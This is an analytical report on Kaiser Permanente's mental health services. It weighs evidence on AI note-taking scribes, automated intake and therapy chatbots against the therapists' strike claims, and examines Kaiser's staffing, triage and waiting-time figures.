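Clinicians are also poor judges of how much time they save. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5 percent thought they were spending less time on notes, but overall the physicians' impressions were unrelated to the measured change. In a pilot with 79 clinicians, described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most participants believed they were saving hours a week outside clinic time, but computer records showed that even heavy users saved only 13.6 minutes a day writing notes. Testimonials from either side of the Kaiser dispute are therefore weak evidence of how much time the tools save.

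Reviewers of the field are cautious. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the evidence on time savings as low-certainty, and its pooled estimate is compatible with no saving. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, counted three randomized trials by June 2026 and found them encouraging, but concluded that AI more often shifts work than reduces it, because clinicians write less but have to check more.

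AI note-taking has taken over some of the work of human scribes. As the University of Wisconsin's health system expanded its use of Abridge, the number of its clinicians using human "virtual scribes" fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. Unlike those scribes, Kaiser's therapists write notes as only a small part of their job, so a bigger caseload is a more realistic risk for them than being replaced.

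### Kaiser's own evaluation

The Permanente Medical Group evaluated AI note-taking in Northern California between October 2023 and December 2024. According to Kaiser Permanente, 7,260 of the group's physicians used it in 2,576,627 visits during that time. Feldheim (2025) reported in *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine* that the researchers estimated users had saved 15,791 hours compared with non-users.

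The time saved comes to 22 seconds a visit, or a little over two hours per physician in more than a year. The top third of users accounted for 89 percent of uses and saved more than twice as much time per note as the others. Even if that third had saved all of the hours, each would have gained only about six minutes a week.

The evaluation was not randomized, and doctors who chose to use the tool heavily may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. It also covered two products, because Kaiser changed vendors partway through. Mental health was among the specialties most likely to use the tool, but the users were physicians, so those in mental health were presumably psychiatrists, and Kaiser doesn't mention therapists in its account.

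In a survey with 102 responses from adult and family medicine doctors, 88 percent said the tool had improved their interactions with patients. Of 118 patients who responded to another survey, two-thirds were comfortable with it and 8 percent felt some discomfort. These are good results for ordinary medical visits, but a patient who is comfortable being recorded while talking about knee pain might object when the subject is an affair or a suicide attempt.

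Kaiser also checked quality during a ten-week pilot in early 2024 that covered 63,000 visits across its regions. Clinicians rated the draft notes after 14 percent of these visits, and 78 percent of the ratings were four or five stars. Some said they corrected drafts in which the software had confused speakers, left things out or made false assumptions. Confusing speakers could be a particular problem in family or group therapy. Two-thirds of the detailed questionnaires came from primary care, so they contained little about mental health.

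### Therapists and their caseloads

The most relevant study of therapists comes from Talkspace, an online therapy company. In *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (2026), McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues, all Talkspace employees, followed 162 full-time and 1,366 contract therapists who used the company's note-writing tool. In a typical week, 94 percent of the full-time therapists used it. They rated only 6.5 percent of the notes, but about 98 percent of those ratings were positive.

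McCrudden and colleagues could not measure time spent on notes, but they did measure caseloads, which Kaiser's therapists are worried about. Full-time therapists' caseloads rose nearly 8 percent, from 18.0 clients a week to 19.4, with no significant change in their hours. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that caseloads may have been growing anyway. An extra client doesn't necessarily mean worse care if the time comes out of paperwork. But the researchers presented the increase as a possible benefit of the software, and a manager at Kaiser could easily see it the same way.

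If Kaiser's therapists saved 16 minutes a day, as the clinicians in the large comparison did, they would have 80 more minutes each week. They could use that time for one more therapy session, or to answer messages that they now answer in unpaid time. The contract's rules on indirect patient care time will largely determine how the time is used.

Talkspace requires therapists to make at least one edit before they submit a note, to prevent them from approving drafts unread. The submitted notes were still 93 percent similar to the drafts on average. That could mean the drafts were good, or that busy therapists changed a word and submitted them.

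The therapists' main clinical objection is that people say less when a machine is recording them. "I believe recording a therapy session changes human behavior," Marcucci-Morris told American Community Media. None of these studies tested this claim. Interviews from ordinary medicine offer some evidence against it, since Wisconsin patients said they could talk more openly when the clinician wasn't typing. But only 20 patients took part, and people who dislike being recorded were probably less likely to volunteer. Patients in that trial almost never refused to be recorded, which could mean they were comfortable or that they found it awkward to say no.

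### More symptoms, fewer diagnoses

Software that only writes notes might still affect what clinicians do, even if, as Kaiser says of Abridge, it makes no decisions about care. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual checkups in Massachusetts. Notes written with AI recorded more psychiatric symptoms than the others. But only 14 percent of visits with an AI scribe led to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral, compared with 17 percent of visits without a scribe in the same period.

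One possible explanation is that clinicians pay less attention when software is taking the notes, which Castro and colleagues compare to pilots relying on autopilot. Another is that clinicians were recording diagnoses differently. Most of the gap came from diagnosis codes, and the differences in antidepressant prescriptions and referrals were not significant. The patients were mostly well, with an average PHQ-9 score of 1.2. A therapist is unlikely to overlook depression in someone who has come to talk about it, so the result gives Kaiser more reason to check its primary care notes than its therapy notes.

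### How well a questionnaire detects depression

Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams introduced the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire in 2001 and suggested a score of 10 as the cutoff for probable major depression. In a 2021 *BMJ* paper, Negeri and colleagues pooled 100 studies and found that this cutoff correctly identified 85 percent of people with major depression and 85 percent of those without it, as judged by careful diagnostic interviews.

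A positive result on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, is more reliable when depression is common among the people taking it. If 1,000 people take it and 100 have major depression, it will catch 85 of them and miss 15. It will also wrongly flag 135 of the other 900, so most of the people it flags won't have major depression. If half of the 1,000 are depressed, which is more plausible among people asking for help, it will catch 425, miss 75 and wrongly flag 75. Leaving out the ninth question, as Kaiser does, barely changes these figures, because few people reach the cutoff only through their answer about death and self-harm.

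These are good results for a free test that takes a few minutes. But they measure how well the questionnaire detects a disorder, while Kaiser's E-Visit uses the answers to recommend a kind of care. Two people who both score 16 may need very different care if one has just lost a job and the other has a history of suicide attempts. The PHQ-9's accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence for using it as part of an assessment than for using it in place of one.

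Scores may also discourage clinicians from writing down what patients tell them. Castro and colleagues cite earlier research in which introducing the PHQ-9 was associated with less documentation of depressive symptoms in doctors' notes.

### Digital intake in England

England's National Health Service has more experience with automated intake. Adults with anxiety or depression can refer themselves to its Talking Therapies program, and some local services let them do so through a chatbot made by Limbic, the company whose tools Kaiser was evaluating in the spring of 2026. The chatbot asks about symptoms and passes the answers to a clinician, who still assesses the patient.

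In a 2023 study of about 65,000 patients, Rollwage and colleagues linked the tool to shorter clinical assessments and waits, fewer dropouts and higher recovery rates. In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study of about 129,000 patients, Habicht and colleagues compared services that adopted the tool with similar ones that didn't. Referrals rose by 15 percent at services that adopted it and 6 percent at the others, with especially large increases among some minority groups.

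Limbic employees led both studies. Neither was randomized, and services that buy new software may be better managed or improving in other ways. Still, the results make it plausible that automated intake can help patients when clinicians stay involved, which is close to what Khalsa, the triage clinician, asked for during the strike. The results offer weaker support for the E-Visit because it gives a recommendation before any clinician has seen the answers. A successful intake tool could also worsen a therapist shortage by increasing referrals.

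A randomized trial that Delgadillo and colleagues published in 2022 came closer to testing an algorithm's decisions. It involved 951 patients with depression in the same English program. Most patients normally start with a brief treatment, such as guided self-help, and move on to full therapy if that fails. In the trial, some clinicians received a machine-learning model's recommendations about which patients should go straight to full therapy. About 52 percent of their patients improved substantially, compared with 45 percent under the usual approach.

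This suggests that an algorithm can help clinicians sort patients. Using the model also cost roughly £100 more per patient, because it sent more people to intensive treatment. An algorithm doesn't inherently lead to cheaper care, and Kaiser could set one to send more patients to its own therapists. But the trial compared the model with a standard sequence of treatments, so it doesn't show whether software would do better than one of Kaiser's former triage clinicians on a 15-minute call.

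### Therapy chatbots

Marcucci-Morris told KQED that many union members fear a shift to "chat-based mental health care." Researchers at Dartmouth College have tested something similar, a generative AI chatbot called Therabot. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Among those with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell by about 6 points in the chatbot group and 2.6 in the waiting group.

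That is a substantial improvement, but the researchers compared the chatbot with a waiting list, not a human therapist. People on the waiting list knew they were getting no treatment, so the chatbot's users may have felt better partly because they expected to. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be at risk or the chatbot gave a bad answer. The trial didn't test what a health plan would be offering if it used a similar chatbot without that monitoring.

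Vaile Wright, the American Psychological Association's head of health care innovation, told NPR (2026) that no AI product could yet replace psychotherapy delivered by a person. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expects AI to improve mental health care, but he told Chatterjee that many current tools are "not well-tested."

Kaiser doesn't appear to offer its members a therapy chatbot, and Staupe told Proof News that none of its technology "substitutes for the human connection" that mental health care requires. If Kaiser reconsiders, the Dartmouth trial's comparison with a waiting list may be more realistic than it seems, because a chatbot wouldn't have to be as good as a therapist to help a patient who would otherwise wait weeks for one. The case for using a chatbot would therefore be strongest where Kaiser had too few therapists.

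## Staffing and waiting-time figures

Kaiser has responded to the claim that it is replacing therapists mainly by saying that it employs more of them than it used to. In its message two days before the strike, it wrote that it had increased its licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25 percent in five years and doubled its "mental health workforce" in ten. It added that it had never had a reduction in force among mental health clinicians in the region.

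Growth of 25 percent in five years is about 4.6 percent a year, and doubling in ten years is about 7.2 percent a year. If both figures covered the same group, Kaiser's staff would have grown by nearly 10 percent a year in the first five years and at less than half that rate since. But Kaiser doesn't name a region for the ten-year figure or define "workforce," which could include trainees, managers and telephone representatives, so the slowdown may not be real.

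The union's own numbers support the five-year figure. About 2,000 therapists went on strike in Northern California in August 2022, and NUHW represented about 2,400 there in March 2026. Both totals are rounded, and the union also represents associates who are not yet licensed. Still, it is hard to argue that Kaiser has been shrinking its therapist staff.

| Group | Period | Change | Average yearly rate |
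|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed clinicians, Northern California (Kaiser) | 5 years | +25% | +4.6% |
| "Mental health workforce," no region given (Kaiser) | 10 years | +100% | +7.2% |
| Therapists in the union's northern unit | August 2022 to March 2026 | About +20% | About +5% |
| Walnut Creek triage team (one of its clinicians) | Just over 3 years | 9 to 3 | About −30% |

### Members and demand

A larger staff doesn't help patients much if the number of patients grows just as fast. Kaiser's therapists serve an estimated 4.6 million people in the region, Insurance Journal reported, or about 1,900 per therapist. Kaiser doesn't appear to have published its regional staffing and membership figures side by side for the past five years. Membership growth would have canceled out the new hiring if Kaiser had only about 3.7 million members there five years ago.

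In 2018 NUHW put the ratio at one full-time clinician for every 3,000 members. The figure of 2,400 therapists is a headcount, not a count of full-time positions, but the therapists would have to average less than two-thirds of full time for the northern ratio to be that bad today, so staffing has probably improved relative to membership since 2018.

Demand may have grown faster than membership, because a larger share of members may now want therapy. Mary Watanabe, the director of the DMHC, told a state Assembly committee in May 2025 that the pandemic and a decline in stigma had led to "huge demand," according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Health* (2025). Kaiser also calls demand "rapidly growing." Neither gave a number. If requests for therapy have risen by more than 4.6 percent a year, Kaiser could have hired steadily and still fallen behind. Watanabe described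 a new dashboard on which Kaiser can track how many appointments patients request each week, so Kaiser should be able to check whether this happened.

### The missing triage jobs

The only published count of triage jobs comes from Harimandir Khalsa, the clinician in Walnut Creek. She told KQED in March that her team had shrunk by two-thirds, and later told Romeo that it had gone from nine people to three. She joined in about mid-2023, so her starting figure dates from before Kaiser changed telephone triage. Six jobs is a large loss for one team but only a quarter of 1 percent of Kaiser's therapists in Northern California.

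Nobody seems to have published a count of triage staff for the whole region. Other Kaiser workers also told Romeo that triage staffing had declined, but the article gives no further numbers. In its July 2026 fact sheet, NUHW wrote only that call-center operators or online questionnaires now "mostly" do triage. This gap in the union's case is surprising because "Triage Clinician" was a formal job title, according to NUHW. The union could ask its members at each clinic how many people held that title in 2023 and how many do now, and Kaiser could produce the figure even more easily.

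The Walnut Creek count could also overstate the loss across the region, because some of the six may have moved to Kaiser's Regional Triage Center, which employs licensed therapists who work remotely. Neither side appears to have said how many people work at the center.

Triage was probably never a large share of therapists' work. At Khalsa's pace of almost two dozen calls a day, even 10,000 calls a week would take only about 87 clinicians, less than 4 percent of the northern therapists. Kaiser has been adding nearly 100 therapists a year. At that rate, it could give almost all telephone triage to clerks and still employ more therapists at the end of a year than at the start.

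Suppose a clinic has 100 therapists, nine of whom do triage. Five years later it has 125, with three in triage. The clinic has grown by 25 percent without laying anyone off, just as Kaiser says it has, but two-thirds of the triage jobs are gone. The number of therapists treating patients has risen from 91 to 122. Kaiser could reasonably call that a good trade, as long as the clerks and the website send patients to the right place.

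Kaiser's statement about reductions in force is also limited to layoffs that eliminate positions. It doesn't cover reassigning people, as Kaiser did with Marcucci-Morris, leaving a job empty after someone quits, or hiring fewer people than Kaiser otherwise would have. The statement is good evidence that Kaiser has not been laying off therapists to replace them with software, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because for most of the years it covers, no software could have done a therapist's job.

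### Thousands of outside providers

Kaiser has expanded its external network much faster than its own staff. In its report to the DMHC for the first half of 2025, Kaiser said it had added about 17,400 non-physician mental health providers since 2022. Nearly 8,100 had joined by August 2024, and another 9,300 joined after that.

Kaiser Permanente's *Update on mental health program progress* (2025) puts the company's total at nearly 35,000 licensed professionals. Kaiser said it had contracted with "thousands" of outside providers and hired "hundreds" of therapists. Even 999 hires would make up less than 6 percent of the increase. NUHW represents about 4,700 professionals at Kaiser in California, or about 13 percent of the total.

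These numbers overstate how much care the network can provide. An outside therapist on Kaiser's list may see its members all week or hardly ever, so the 17,400 new therapists provide far less care than 17,400 full-time therapists would. Kaiser also gave the same figure in its report for the last quarter of 2025, so either the network had stopped growing or nobody had updated the number.

The long strike in Southern California tested how well outside therapists could replace Kaiser's own. Kaiser told the DMHC that temporary workers and the external network gave it enough providers to offer members timely appointments.

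The regulator's complaint figures give this some support. Watanabe told the Assembly committee that the department's help center had received 153 complaints in nearly seven months of that strike, or about five a week. Fewer than a third were about timely care, and most came from patients who wanted to see their own striking therapist. During the ten-week northern strike in 2022, the center received nearly 500 complaints, or about 50 a week, mostly about timely care. The strikes were in different regions, and the department was meeting with Kaiser at least weekly during the later one, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

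The northern region still does worse at getting patients to outside providers. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan reported in April 2026 that it directly booked an appointment for about 60 percent of patients it referred to outside providers in Northern California, compared with more than 98 percent in Southern California. The other 40 percent in the north presumably had to arrange their own, and some may have given up. Kaiser was still developing a way to monitor how many referred patients connect with a provider. Watanabe had described this "lack of visibility" into the external network as one of the gaps that led to the 2023 settlement.

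### How Kaiser measures waits

The quarterly reports that the settlement requires contain little about how long patients wait. Kaiser Permanente wrote that between December 2024 and March 2025 it met or exceeded state requirements for first, follow-up, urgent and non-urgent appointments, with results "ranging from 89 percent to 100 percent." It did not say which kind of appointment had the 89 percent result, or whether patients in the north waited longer than those in the south. In its report for the last quarter of 2025, Kaiser made the same claim for the whole year but gave no percentages.

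A result of 89 percent can satisfy the state's standard. Dan Southard, the DMHC's chief deputy director, told the Assembly committee that health plans survey a sample of their providers each year, and that at least 70 percent must be offering an appointment within the legal limit. Kaiser did not say whether its own percentages came from such a survey or from patients' actual bookings. The two can differ, because if nine out of ten therapists in a survey have an opening within the legal limit, the result is 90 percent even if most patients are waiting for the tenth.

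For return visits, Kaiser said the clinician records after each appointment what kind of care the patient should have next. If it is individual therapy, the clinician must also record either that the patient should return within ten days or that a longer wait would do no harm. Kaiser then checks whether patients who needed to return within ten days had an appointment in time.

State law allows this exception, and it makes sense for someone who is nearly finished with treatment. But it means a high score doesn't necessarily reflect short waits. In its work plan, Kaiser measures the percentage of members who get an appointment on time "or documentation of non-detriment." Suppose 60 out of 100 patients return within ten days, 30 wait longer with a note that the delay is harmless, and 10 wait longer without one. Kaiser could report 90 percent compliance even though 40 patients waited more than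 ten days. A therapist whose next opening is five weeks away may also feel some pressure to write the note.

Kaiser audits these notes every month but doesn't appear to have published how often clinicians use the exception. It also hasn't published an average wait to compare with the 21.4 business days between individual therapy appointments that the DMHC reported for late 2022. Kaiser may well have shortened that wait, since it now has more therapists and many more outside providers.

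### The new "front door"

Kaiser told the DMHC that it had redesigned its northern intake process, the "front door" to mental health care, so that members have "fewer touch points and redundancies" before they start treatment. Members can now book a first appointment online. Kaiser also published a single phone number for the region in December 2025 and put it on its main website the next month. It later added addiction therapy appointments to the line.

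This seems to be largely the reorganization that the therapists object to. Patients who go straight to an intake appointment skip the call with a triage clinician, which was a touch point. Removing this step also addressed one of the DMHC's criticisms from 2023. But in its report for the last quarter of 2025, Kaiser did not mention that unlicensed representatives answer the new line, or give any figures on how often they send patients to the wrong service.

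### Who checks the figures

Kaiser writes these reports itself, and most of their figures describe activity rather than results. Kaiser said it had audited more than 50,000 treatment plans by the end of 2025 but did not say how many passed. It sent surveys to 380,000 current and former members and received just over 6,000 responses, a rate of less than 2 percent. It did not report how satisfied the respondents were.

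Kaiser's report for the last quarter of 2025 also has inconsistent figures for its therapist training program. In the summary, Kaiser reported nearly 230 graduates and 276 current students, exactly as in the previous report, but later in the document it reported nearly 276 graduates and 273 students. The mistake is harmless, but it suggests that nobody checked the numbers closely.

Watanabe told the Assembly committee in May 2025 that the DMHC would probably post the first report within a couple of weeks. In October, NUHW complained that the department still had not released any. For the May hearing, Kaiser provided a two-page letter instead of sending someone to answer questions.

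The regulator's most recent detailed findings are less favorable to Kaiser. In February 2025 the DMHC published the results of a survey it began in May 2022. It found 11 deficiencies in Northern California, eight in Southern California and one statewide, mainly in providing timely urgent, routine and follow-up appointments. According to NUHW, the department found that Kaiser had still not corrected 19 of the 20. These findings don't directly contradict Kaiser's percentages for 2025, because the survey began nearly three years earlier.

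The DMHC said it would check Kaiser's claims through its own on-site review and a follow-up survey. Kaiser's extended deadline for completing the corrections passed in October 2026. As of early December, the department does not appear to have announced whether Kaiser met its obligations or has to pay the remaining $10 million of its fine.
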